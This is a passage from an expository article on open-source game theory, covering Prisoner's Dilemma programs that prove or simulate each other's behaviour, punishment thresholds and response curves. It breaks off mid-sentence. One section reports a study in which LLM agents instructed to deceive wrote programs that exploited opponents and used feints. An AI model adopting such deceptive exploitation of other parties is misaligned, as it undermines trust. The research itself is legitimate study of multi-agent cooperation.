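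Oesterheld answered that a program could analyse the two codes before running them, as a compiler does when it optimizes a program. If the analysis finds that the opponent is an εGFB, the programs don't need to call each other. The retaliator can draw the length of the chain at random from the right distribution, take the opening move of whichever program comes last, and apply the two reply rules in turn. For two copies of εGFB, the opening move is cooperation and both rules copy the other program's move, so the compiler can skip these steps and output "cooperate".

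In simple cases, an equation can replace the random draw. Take εGFB against the version that starts from defection, and let p be the probability that εGFB cooperates. The other program cooperates only if it simulates εGFB and the simulation cooperates, which has probability (1 − ε)p. So p = ε + (1 − ε)²p, which gives p = 1/(2 − ε). At ε = 0.1, that is the 53% given earlier for this match.

An analysis of this kind checks only for specific patterns, so it takes little computation. If it doesn't recognize the opponent, the program runs the code as usual. It loses some time but acts as it would have without the analysis.

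Filan suggested searching for a proof first and simulating only if the search fails. This hybrid cooperates with every opponent whose cooperation it can prove, and it can also handle a neural network. But it loses DUPOC's complete protection, because against a defector the search fails and the program falls back on εGFB, so it cooperates with probability ε. The search also adds computation to every simulation. If two copies have a budget too small to prove their cooperation, each program in the chain repeats the failed search, so the search runs 20 times on average at ε = 0.05. Filan also considered comparing the texts first, which takes almost no time but, as he noted, has CliqueBot's weakness.

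*A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes the most ambitious shortcut, a failed attempt to recognize "nice" programs without nested simulation. A nice program does not exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. The retaliator edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing each call that runs the retaliator with the answer "cooperate". If the edited code can no longer defect, the retaliator cooperates. This works immediately for εGFB, because both of its branches then lead to cooperation.

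The first version could be exploited. An opponent could test whether the retaliator cooperates with an unconditional defector, and defect if the answer was no. The true answer is no, so this opponent defects, but the edit changed the answer to yes, so it passed the retaliator's check. The author fixed this by editing only those calls in which the opponent tests how the retaliator acts towards it. The fix also requires banning tricks such as copying the retaliator's code under another name.

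The post ends with two problems that the author does not expect further patches to solve. First, two copies of the retaliator defect against each other, because neither ever runs its opponent, so the edit finds nothing to replace and the analysis gets stuck. Treating edited copies as if they were the opponent would fix this, but it would allow exploitation by a program that rewrites the retaliator's code to "defect" and then tests that. The second problem is BudgetBot, which the retaliator rightly certifies as nice and cooperates with, but which then runs out of time in the real game and defects.

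### Tournaments and language models

Players who write programs under real limits often use neither proofs nor simulations. Filan took part in a tournament connected with the prediction market Manifold, where players could enter up to three short JavaScript programs. A program that ran for too long was disqualified, a harsher penalty than any single defection. Some players wrote clever programs within the length limit, but Filan thinks that for the others a simple check of the opponent's text was better than nothing. He realized afterwards that, because betting on the result was possible, a player could bet on one program and enter others that cooperated only with it.

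Oesterheld guesses that perhaps 30% of the entries in such tournaments do nothing useful, which affects the choice of test. An elaborate proof search or a deep chain of simulations is wasted on a program that only looks for a certain word, because running its code once is enough to predict it. Duclaux and colleagues took some of the programs in their libraries from a contest that Alex Mennen ran on LessWrong in 2013.

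A language model can read the opponent's code and guess what it will do, which takes one call to the model whatever the values of k and ε. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* measured the accuracy of such guesses on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from the Axelrod library, a public collection of Python programs. For each strategy, a model had to predict from the code alone whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. One version of the test removed comments and class names, and another replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

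| Model | Original code | Without comments and class names | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models did well even without helpful names, so they were following the logic of the code to some extent. They made significantly more mistakes about programs that use random numbers, as εGFB does.

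This level of accuracy would be enough to deter defection. If a retaliator guesses the opponent's move correctly with probability a, a cooperator earns 3a and a defector earns 3(1 − a) + 1. Cooperating earns more if a is above 2/3. At 88%, a cooperator earns 2.64 and a defector 1.36. But the benchmark is easier than the real task, because its strategies face a fixed opponent and nobody wrote them to mislead a reader. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

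In the same study, two agents based on the language model Kimi K2 competed over ten programming rounds. In each round, each agent wrote a Python program that could read the other's code and that played ten rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and hurt each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Before writing, an agent could study its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

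Some agents were told only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where that helped. The agents wrote code that parsed the opponent's program, and they revised this code from round to round. The cooperative agents mostly added countermeasures against exploitation, and they also used direct imitation the most. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not earn substantially more than their opponents.

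## Whether the threatened program can check the threat

A threat deters only if the threatened side can tell that the punishment would follow. The player can work this out before submitting a program, or the program can compute it from the opponent's code during the game.

A player can easily check that DUPOC would defect against a defector, because DUPOC defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound system has no such proof for a defector. Program equilibrium requires only that the players can make this check, since they are the ones who compare programs. Two copies of DUPOC deter both players, although neither copy works out what the other would do to a defector.

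The program's own check matters because players submit at the same time and may not know which program they will face. A program does better by cooperating with a retaliator and defecting against a program that always cooperates. Only a program that can tell the two apart gets 3 against the retaliator and 4 against the program that always cooperates.

### Why DUPOC's punishment is hard to prove

The player's argument relies on the soundness of Peano arithmetic, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. Suppose a program that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic must prove that DUPOC would punish an unconditional defector. Let B be "the defector cooperates with DUPOC".

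1. ⊢ not B, from the defector's code.
2. ⊢ □B ↔ □(0 = 1). A proof of B would contradict line 1, and from a contradiction everything follows, including B.
3. ⊢ (DUPOC defects against the defector) ↔ not □(0 = 1), because DUPOC defects exactly when there is no proof of B.

The right-hand side of line 3 means that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove this, so it cannot prove that the punishment would come. PA+1 has the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom, so it immediately proves that the punishment would come.

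The checker needs one more assumption than the retaliator. Barasz and colleagues define a tower of systems in which PA+2 is PA+1 plus the assumption that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If DUPOC searched for proofs in PA+1, a checker would need PA+2. Filan noted that when a program uses too strong a system, it is difficult for others to prove things about it.

DUPOC's reward for cooperation does not have this problem, because DUPOC cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation, and Peano arithmetic can prove that such a proof exists. CUPOD, by contrast, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, so Peano arithmetic can prove that CUPOD punishes an unconditional defector, but not that it spares an unconditional cooperator. A threatened program needs to know both, because the deterrent is the difference between the two treatments.

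### PrudentBot

PrudentBot, which Barasz and colleagues introduced, checks whether its opponent would punish a defector:

```
PrudentBot, given the opponent's code:
    if PA proves "the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot"
       and PA+1 proves "the opponent defects against
                        an unconditional defector":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

No opponent can exploit PrudentBot, because it cooperates only with opponents that provably cooperate with it. It also defects against programs that would cooperate even with an unconditional defector.

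The punishment test has to involve a third program. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a modal agent tests its opponent only against itself and provably cooperates with DUPOC, it also provably cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. DUPOC finds the proof that the agent cooperates and provably cooperates in return. Both opponents therefore provably cooperate with the agent, so its formula gives the same answer for both.

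The stage method shows why the punishment test uses PA+1. Peano arithmetic proves what holds at every stage, and PA+1 proves what holds from stage 1 on.

| Program | Opponent | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | Always defects | C | D | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot | Its copy | C | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot | Always cooperates | C | C | D | D | D |
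| Variant with both tests in PA | Its copy | C | D | D | D | D |

PrudentBot punishes the defector from stage 1 onwards, so its copy can verify the punishment in PA+1 but not in Peano arithmetic. The variant in the last row fails to verify the punishment and defects against its own copy.

A still stronger system for the punishment test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more programs, and Barasz and colleagues note that this does not make it less safe. One example is the program, discussed under *Is there only one FairBot*, that cooperates if it can prove that there is a proof of the opponent's cooperation. This program punishes a defector only from stage 2 onwards, so PrudentBot defects against it even though it does retaliate. With PA+2 in the punishment test, both would cooperate.

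Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive unconditional cooperators out of a population, which would make it harder for defectors to survive. In 2022, Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with a finite proof budget exists.

### Certifying a failed search

If a proof search has a finite budget, Peano arithmetic can prove that the search failed, but the proof may be too long for the search itself to find. For example, a program from Duclaux and colleagues searches for a proof that it defects, and defects because no such proof fits within its budget.

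Logicians have long asked how much longer the proof has to be. Let Con(n) be the statement "no proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction". Pavel Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) studies the length of the shortest proof of Con(n). A proof that listed every string of up to n symbols would grow exponentially with n, but there are proofs whose length is at most a polynomial in n. They work because Peano arithmetic can define truth for statements up to a given size, though not for all statements at once. A proof of n symbols contains only statements of at most n symbols, so Peano arithmetic can show that its axioms are true and that each step preserves truth. The last line therefore cannot be a contradiction.

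Harvey Friedman and Pudlák showed that the proof needs at least n^c symbols, for some constant c above zero. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that this lower limit implies Gödel's theorem. If the system could prove Con(n) for all n at once, it could prove each case by filling in n, which takes only about log n symbols. That is less than n^c when n is large.

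Programs that check each other with the same budget k need a proof of Con(k) that fits in about k symbols, and the known bounds on proof length don't settle whether one exists. Duclaux and colleagues call this question the bounded consistency problem. With a budget of a million symbols, the shortest proof would take about a thousand symbols if its length grew like the square root of k, and about a trillion if it grew like the square of k.

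The checker can avoid the problem with a much larger budget, since a budget polynomial in k is enough to certify that a search with budget k fails. This may not work if the retaliator uses a stronger system than the checker. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that a theory T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T), the theory that adds to T the assumption that T is consistent. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial increase in budget would let a checker that uses Peano arithmetic verify the threat of a DUPOC that searches in PA+1.

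### Nine open pairings

Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, which form 78 pairings, counting each program's match with itself. They determined the outcomes of 69. The outcomes of the other nine depend on whether a certificate of some failed search fits into the budget, and showing that it does would solve the bounded consistency problem. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the two programs in the set that cooperate only after finding a proof.

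DUPOC's match with DBot shows how this can hurt a program that responds to the threat. DBot cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC defects against an unconditional defector. DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove that DBot cooperates, which requires proving that its own search fails against the defector. If that proof doesn't fit into k symbols, DUPOC defects and DBot earns 0.

Duclaux and colleagues also answered Critch and colleagues' question by building a PrudentBot that runs both tests with the same budget k in one system. The table gives PrudentBot's outcomes for large k, with its own action first.

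| Opponent | If the certificate does not fit | If it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Its copy | D, D | C, C |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |
| Always cooperates | D, C | D, C |
| Always defects | D, D | D, D |
| TitForTatBot | D, D | D, D |

Two copies therefore earn either 3 each or 1 each, and nobody knows which. Two copies of DUPOC cooperate in either case. TitForTatBot copies how its opponent treats an unconditional cooperator, so it defects against PrudentBot, which exploits that cooperator.

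Duclaux and colleagues say that programs with budgets have no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget. That is true of their programs, which all search in the same system, but a bounded PrudentBot could run its punishment test in that system plus the assumption that the system is consistent. A general proof that PrudentBot punishes defectors would then have a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k would add only about log k symbols. Two copies of this PrudentBot should then cooperate for large k, whatever the answer to the open problem.

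### Running the punisher

The threatened program can avoid these difficulties by running the retaliator against an unconditional defector. εGFB, which cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated move, defects in such a run with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, at least one of two runs shows the punishment 99% of the time, and each run takes almost no computation. The same check works on DUPOC, but it takes exponential time because DUPOC searches for a proof and fails to find one.

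Rarer punishments take more runs to detect. If a retaliator punishes 5% of the time, the chance that n runs show no punishment is 0.95^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. If 59 runs show no punishment, the rate is probably below 5%, but it may not be zero.

A single sighting shows that the rate is above zero, and a retaliator that punishes half the time would produce one just as well. Whether a threat deters depends on the rate, so the checker has to estimate it. For an estimate within one percentage point, again with 95% confidence, the number of runs is

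n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

This assumes a rate of around 5%. If the rate is unknown, the checker has to allow for the worst case, 50%, which takes about 9,600 runs.

A proof can give the exact probability of punishment. Suppose the retaliator reads ten random bits as a number from 0 to 1,023 and punishes if it is below 51. Peano arithmetic can prove, from the line of code that makes the comparison, that exactly 51 of the 1,024 bit strings lead to punishment, because this is a statement about whole numbers. The probability is 51/1,024, or about 4.98%. For εGFB, the proof takes a few lines, because only its grounding line cooperates with an unconditional defector. Critch and colleagues' probabilistic version of DUPOC already searches for proofs about how likely the opponent is to cooperate.

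Neither proof needs PA+1, because the run on each bit string ends in a definite action and no step depends on a search failing. But for a large neural network, such a proof would be far too long, so sampling is the practical choice.

### A version of me that defects

PrudentBot and the simulating checker both test how the retaliator treats an unconditional defector. This differs from the question facing the threatened program, which Oesterheld put to Filan as "if I defected against my opponent, would they still cooperate?" Filan called PrudentBot's test the wrong counterfactual.

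TitForTatBot passes the punishment test because it defects against an unconditional defector, but a program such as OBot can still defect against it and earn 4. How a program would treat a defecting version of its opponent therefore depends on whether that version defects everywhere or only in this match. The test can also reject a program whose threat is real. A retaliator might treat everyone, including PrudentBot, as DUPOC does, except that it cooperates with unconditional defectors. PrudentBot defects against it, and both earn 1.

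Barasz and colleagues say that provability offers "a genuine framework for counterfactual reasoning". It does give definite answers, but a program that provably cooperates can prove anything about what would follow if it defected, because the "if" part is false. In the interview, Oesterheld considered a program that asks the question directly, as an extension of the proof-based programs. With CIMCIC's test as its second step, it looks like this:

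```
if there is a proof of "if I defect, the opponent cooperates":
    defect
else if there is a proof of "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates":
    cooperate
else:
    defect
```

The program exploits an unconditional cooperator and defects against an unconditional defector. Against its copy, the first conditional becomes "if I defect, I cooperate", which is equivalent to "I cooperate". If the program found a proof of this, it would defect and make the proven statement false, so a sound system has no such proof short enough for its search. The second conditional becomes "if I cooperate, I cooperate", which is trivially true, so the copies cooperate. The program that searches for a proof of its own defection behaves the same way with the two actions exchanged.

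Oesterheld suspected this kind of problem, because analysing the program requires proving that its first condition does not trigger. The stage method, which assumes unlimited budgets, confirms the problem for the match with DUPOC. At stage 0 everything counts as provable, so the program defects. Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that the program cooperates, and DUPOC defects. The program then cannot prove that its cooperation would lead DUPOC to cooperate, so it defects too. Each gets 1, whereas a plain CIMCIC and DUPOC would get 3 each.

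A simulation-based program has no cleaner way to check how its opponent would respond to defection. Filan noted that it can run the opponent against a different program or against itself, but that it is unclear how to specify a version of itself that defects. It could find where in memory the opponent stores the result of simulating it and overwrite that result with "defect", but Filan considered this hacky.

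Oesterheld pointed to games in which programs can run each other but cannot read each other's code. In such games, a checker could replace every call to itself with a fixed action. The result is well defined but can be misleading. For example, TitForTatBot calls the checker with an unconditional cooperator as its opponent. If the checker replaced that call with "defect", TitForTatBot would appear to punish a defection that it never detects.

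In a repeated game, a player can defect once and see what happens. The simulating programs of Cooper and colleagues, which reconstruct an imaginary repeated game from shared random numbers, could do the same while making only one real move. Suppose a program defects on step 1, cooperates on step 2, and from step 3 onwards cooperates only if the opponent defected on step 2. With ε = 0.1 for both players, the real move falls on step 1 with probability 0.1, on step 2 with probability 0.09, and on a later step with probability 0.81.

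| Opponent | The probing program earns | Tit for tat would earn |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.83 | 3 |
| Always cooperates | 3.91 | 3 |
| A copy of the program in question | 1.18 | 3 |

If the opponents are only tit for tat and unconditional cooperators, probing is worthwhile once more than about 16% of them are unconditional cooperators. Two probing programs do badly against each other because both defect on step 1 and cooperate on step 2, so each classifies the other as a program that doesn't punish. For repeated games, Filan suggested defecting at random moments and forgiving a little more than usual, in case the other player is also probing.

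## Punishment in degrees and by chance

Both DUPOC and εGFB punish with a full defection, which lowers the opponent's payoff by 3, although the opponent gains only 1 by defecting. A milder threat can differ in how much harm the punishment does and in how the chance of punishment grows as the opponent defects more often.

Either kind of program can reduce the harm by punishing only with some probability. Suppose DUPOC, when it finds no proof, defects with probability s and otherwise cooperates. An unconditional defector then earns 3(1 − s) + 1, which is below 3 if s is above 1/3. Two copies still cooperate, because Löb's argument uses only the branch in which a program has found its proof. Milder punishment also lowers DUPOC's own payoff against a defector. With s = 0.4, DUPOC earns 0.4 instead of 1, and the defector earns 2.8.

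In some games the harshest punishment is to choose an action at random. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match while player 2 wins if they differ. A player can hold the other to an even chance of winning only by showing heads with probability one half. Deterministic modal agents cannot do this, and for any finite set of them there is another modal agent that beats them all.

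The two methods of prediction differ in how punishment varies with the opponent's behaviour. Let d be the probability that the opponent defects, and let f(d) be the probability that the retaliator punishes it. The opponent earns

3(1 − f(d)) + d

The function f is the retaliator's response curve.

### Marginal deterrence

DUPOC tests whether the opponent cooperates whatever random numbers the opponent draws. An opponent that defects 1% of the time fails this test, just as an unconditional defector does. DUPOC's response curve therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as d is above zero. The opponent then earns d, which is 0.01 if it defects 1% of the time, 0.5 if it defects half the time and 1 if it always defects.

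A player who can choose any program can avoid the jump by cooperating, but one whose program will sometimes defect has no reason to defect only occasionally. Economists say that such a threat lacks marginal deterrence. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who loses a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take 5,000. Stigler concludes that expected penalties must rise with expected gains, so that a larger offence never brings a net profit.

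In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an opponent that raises d by a small amount gains that amount and loses 3 times the resulting increase in f. This condition therefore requires the response curve to rise by more than a third of any increase in d.

Some programs defect occasionally without trying to exploit anyone. A program may defect at random to test whether its opponent punishes defection, and a simulating program that starts from defection defects with probability ε even against an unconditional cooperator. DUPOC defects against both. By contrast, *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) finds that the law should permit some range of very minor acts. In its model, offenders choose how harmful an act to commit, and the authorities monitor all acts at the same rate but can punish them differently.

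### Accepting a provable probability

A proof-based program can permit minor defection by asking for less. Oesterheld told Filan that tests such as "the opponent cooperates with at least a certain probability" can be well defined. With a threshold θ, DUPOC becomes:

```
DUPOC(k, θ), given the opponent's code:
    go through all proofs of up to k symbols
    if one of them proves "the opponent cooperates with
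            DUPOC(k, θ) with probability at least θ":
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

Peano arithmetic can express this probability by counting strings of random bits, as in the earlier proof about a punishment rate. Oesterheld shows that such counting is enough for programs like εGFB. For θ = 15/16, the statement to prove is that at least 15 of the 16 possible values of the first four bits lead the opponent to cooperate, whatever bits follow. This is true of an opponent that defects only when its first four bits are all 1. If the opponent uses more bits, the count is over longer initial strings.

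Because the statement gives only a lower bound on the probability, the proof can ignore initial sequences of random bits whose outcome is hard to settle. Oesterheld notes that proving that εGFB halts against itself with probability 1 may be subtle. A bound slightly below 1 is easier to prove. With ε = 1/8, each coin toss uses three bits, and the chain of simulations continues past thirty tosses with probability (7/8)³⁰, or about 1.8%. All shorter chains end in cooperation, so 90 bits are enough to prove that two copies cooperate with probability at least 98%.

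The opponent's best reply to a threshold is easy to find. Suppose the opponent provably cooperates with probability q.

1. If q is at least θ, DUPOC cooperates and the opponent earns 3 + (1 − q). This is largest at q = θ, where it equals 4 − θ.
2. If q is below θ, DUPOC defects and the opponent earns 1 − q, which is at most 1.

Since 4 − θ is always at least 3, the best reply is to defect exactly 1 − θ of the time.

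| Threshold θ | Opponent's best defection rate | Opponent earns | DUPOC earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 3.05 | 2.85 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.10 | 2.70 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3.50 | 1.50 |

Each permitted defection raises the opponent's payoff by 1 and lowers that of DUPOC's player by 3. Two copies of DUPOC with a threshold below 1 cooperate fully by Löb's theorem, but they are not in program equilibrium, because either player could gain by switching to a program that defects as often as the threshold allows.

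The allowance helps against an opponent that cannot cooperate with certainty. For example, the simulating program that starts from defection, with ε = 0.1, cooperates with probability at most 0.9. Plain DUPOC therefore defects against it, the simulating program copies the defection, and each player earns 1. With θ = 0.9, both can cooperate. Let P be the statement "the simulating program cooperates with probability at least 0.9".

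1. ⊢ □P → DUPOC cooperates, by the definition of DUPOC(k, 0.9).
2. ⊢ (DUPOC cooperates) → P, because the simulating program copies the cooperation in nine cases out of ten.
3. ⊢ □P → P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ⊢ P, by Löb's theorem.

With the lenient threshold, DUPOC now cooperates and earns 2.7, while the simulating program earns 3.1. DUPOC would earn only 1 if its threshold were strict.

A threshold can also apply to uncertainty about which program the opponent is. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that receive a probability distribution over possible opponents instead of the opponent's code. For each possible opponent, their TauDupocBot searches for a proof that the opponent cooperates with a TauDupocBot it recognizes. It cooperates if the opponents for which it finds such proofs have a total probability of at least α, its caution parameter. Soundness no longer fully protects it, because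 the actual opponent may be one for which it found no proof.

The incentives also differ from those under θ, where a player's defections count only against that player. Suppose TauDupocBot cannot tell twenty programs apart, gives each the same probability, and uses α = 0.95. If one of the twenty defects, TauDupocBot still cooperates with all of them, so the defector earns 4. If a second one also defects, the total probability of cooperation falls to 0.9 and TauDupocBot defects against all twenty, including the eighteen cooperators.

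Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information the programs in their eight-program library received about each other. More information raised both the most cooperation an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that evolving populations reached. This held at every level of caution they tested, apart from narrow ranges where information was scarce. They also cite earlier work by Oesterheld and others in which a program receives one number, its similarity to the opponent's program, and can respond with any probability of cooperating.

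### A series of thresholds

With a single threshold, the response curve still jumps, only further along. A program can approximate a slope by testing several thresholds 1 = p₀ > p₁ > … > pₙ = 0 and cooperating with a different probability at each, where the probabilities are 1 = r₀ > r₁ > … > rₙ.

```
for j = 0, 1, 2, …, n:
    go through all proofs of up to k symbols
    if one of them proves "the opponent cooperates with this
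            program with probability at least p_j":
        cooperate with probability r_j, otherwise defect
        stop
```

An opponent that reaches threshold p_j but not the one above it receives cooperation at rate r_j. On this step it does best by cooperating just often enough, with probability p_j, and it earns

3r_j + 1 − p_j

It prefers step j to the step below if 3r_j + 1 − p_j is greater than 3r_{j+1} + 1 − p_{j+1}, which simplifies to

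3(r_j − r_{j+1}) > p_j − p_{j+1}

So each drop in the program's cooperation must exceed a third of the drop in the opponent's. If this holds at every step, full cooperation is the opponent's best reply, and cooperating just often enough for one threshold earns more than cooperating just often enough for any lower one. The following series satisfies the condition:

| Provable cooperation p_j | Program's cooperation rate r_j | Opponent earns | Program earns |
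|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 0.50 |

Within a step, an opponent still has no incentive to defect less. If it cannot get its defection rate below 11%, it misses the 0.9 threshold and is punished no more for defecting half the time. Adding thresholds makes the steps smaller, and the running time grows only in proportion to their number, though each failed search uses its full budget.

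Two copies of this program should cooperate fully, and they do if the searches start at the top. Let P be "the program cooperates with its copy with probability 1".

1. ⊢ □P → P. If P has a proof, the search for the top threshold finds it before any other search begins, and the program cooperates with probability r₀ = 1.
2. ⊢ P, by Löb's theorem. With finite budgets, the bounded version gives the same result for large k.

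Two copies of the program would do worse if they searched from the lowest level up. The statement "the opponent cooperates with probability at least 0" is trivially provable, so both would stop there, cooperate half the time and earn 2 each. If they started at 0.5 instead, each would earn 2.5. A proof that the other copy cooperates at least half the time makes the program cooperate with probability 0.75, which makes the statement true, so the proof exists by Löb's theorem. Each of these levels is self-fulfilling, so the order of the searches determines the outcome.

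A proof that the opponent reaches p₁ guarantees that the program cooperates at rate r₁ or higher, since success in the top search would only raise the rate. Other threshold programs need only this lower bound, which is easier to prove than the exact rate. Proving that the program plays exactly r₁ against an opponent requires showing that the top search fails, which can take a great deal of computation or be impossible within a budget.

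The series does less well than DUPOC with θ = 0.9 against the simulating program that starts from defection. At the 0.9 step, the series would cooperate at rate 0.95, so the simulating program would cooperate with probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is too low to stay on that step. At the 0.5 step, the series cooperates at rate 0.75 and the program with probability 0.675, which is enough. The series then earns 2.28 and its opponent 2.58. To keep this opponent at the 0.9 step, the series would have to cooperate there at rate 1, which would let every other player defect 10% of the time without punishment.

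### One simulation gives a proportional response

A simulating program gets a sloping response curve from a single run. Let it punish with probability λ after it has seen a defection:

```
with probability ε:
    cooperate
otherwise:
    run the opponent's code with this program as its opponent
    if the simulated opponent cooperates:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect with probability λ, otherwise cooperate
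```

The program defects only if it simulates, sees a defection and then decides to punish. The probability of all this is (1 − ε)λd, so f is a straight line, and the opponent earns

3(1 − (1 − ε)λd) + d = 3 + d(1 − 3(1 − ε)λ)

If the factor after d is negative, each further bit of defection costs the opponent more than it gains. This requires

λ > 1/(3(1 − ε))

With ε = 0.05, the smallest deterrent rate is 1/2.85, or about 0.35. At exactly this rate, the opponent earns 3 whatever it does.

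| Punishment rate λ, with ε = 0.05 | An unconditional defector earns | The program earns against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.58 | 0.48 |
| 1 (εGFB) | 1.15 | 0.95 |

The program observes one move, which is a defection with probability d, so its expected punishment is proportional to d even though it never learns d. An opponent that defects 1% of the time gets, on average, a hundredth of the punishment that an unconditional defector gets. Two copies of the program still cooperate at any λ, because their chain of simulations ends in cooperation and no program in it observes a defection.

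Cooper and colleagues don't discuss mild punishment rates specifically, but their framework can also accommodate a rate λ because the rules their programs follow may use random numbers. In his conversation with Filan, Oesterheld similarly suggested that when an opponent cooperates in a way slightly biased towards itself, a program could stay somewhat cooperative and punish just enough to make the bias unprofitable.

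The same factor of one third appears in a model with no proofs or simulations. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, let each player choose a number x, and each player then cooperates with probability

σ(own x + γ × the other's x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The coupling γ measures how strongly a player reacts to the other's number. Todorov and colleagues ask when players who adjust their numbers in small steps, each seeking a higher payoff, move towards cooperation. With the payoffs used here, a player near x = 0 who raises their number lowers their payoff by 1 for each unit of extra cooperation and raises it by 3γ through the other player's reaction. The increase therefore benefits the player only if γ exceeds 1/3.

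Their condition covers only small steps from the middle. Suppose x can range from −5 to 5 and γ = 0.5. If both players choose 5, each cooperates almost always and earns 3.00. A player who switches to −5 reduces the other's probability of cooperating only from 0.999 to 0.924 and earns 3.70. The curve σ is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends, so the threat is weakest where both players cooperate. With γ = 1, the same switch lowers the other's probability of cooperating to 0.5 and earns only 2.00. Todorov and colleagues therefore add a separate test for equilibrium. They also tried neural networks as response rules. Networks that initially reacted strongly enough to the other player learned to cooperate, while those that initially did not react at all did not reliably do so.

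### Several runs, and other curves

A program that runs its opponent m times can choose from more curves. Let it punish with probability b_j if it sees j defections in m independent runs. Leaving aside the grounding probability ε, the response curve is

f(d) = the sum over j from 0 to m of b_j × C(m, j) × d^j × (1 − d)^(m−j)

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of m. The formula is the Bernstein form of a polynomial of degree m. Every polynomial whose coefficients b_j in this form lie between 0 and 1 is a possible response curve.

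With two runs, the program can either punish only if both show a defection, which gives f(d) = d², or punish if at least one does, which gives f(d) = 2d − d². The table shows what the opponent earns.

| Opponent defects with probability | One run | Two runs, both must show defection | Two runs, one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.98 | 3.01 | 2.95 |
| 10% | 2.80 | 3.07 | 2.53 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.75 | 1.25 |
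| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The rule that requires two defections rewards occasional defection. An opponent that defects with probability d earns 3 + d − 3d², which peaks at 3.08 when d = 1/6. The rule that requires only one defection punishes occasional defection more harshly, but it stops deterring further defection once the opponent defects most of the time. An opponent that defects five times in six earns 0.92 and can raise this to 1 by always defecting. With 59 runs and the one-defection rule, an opponent that defects 1% of the time is punished 45% of the time, and the curve begins to resemble DUPOC's jump.

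To deter at every level, f must everywhere rise faster than d/3. The slope of a polynomial in Bernstein form is a weighted average of the differences m(b_{j+1} − b_j), so it is enough if

3(b_{j+1} − b_j) > 1/m

for every j. This is the condition for a series of thresholds spaced 1/m apart.

Programs that simulate each other cannot use these curves at small ε. If every program starts two runs with probability 1 − ε, most of the resulting trees of simulations never end, as the calculation of running costs showed. Oesterheld mentioned to Filan that a program might start two simulations with low probability. If a program starts no run with probability ε, two with probability δ and otherwise one, it starts 1 − ε + δ runs on average, which is below 1 only if δ is less than ε. At ε = 0.05, at least 90% of calls must then use a single run, so the response curve stays close to a straight line.

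Shared random numbers let the programs of Cooper and colleagues reconstruct a whole imaginary history, with an average of 19 earlier steps at ε = 0.05, and a program can count the defections in it. The opponent can limit how much a program learns from the count by using pirate 1's trick, which makes the history contain either no defections or only defections.

### Asking for the probability itself

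A reflective oracle would remove the limit on the shape of the curve. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it as a device that answers questions of the form "is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may consult the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and may answer at random if the two are equal.

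The random answers prevent a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be false. If the oracle instead answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and at that value the oracle may answer randomly. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that handles all such queries at once.

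With the oracle, a program can estimate its opponent's probability of cooperating by repeated halving. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then, depending on the answer, whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to an interval of width 1/1,024. According to the post *reflective oracles and superationality*, a precision of δ takes on the order of log(1/δ) questions.

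The program can even match the probability q exactly:

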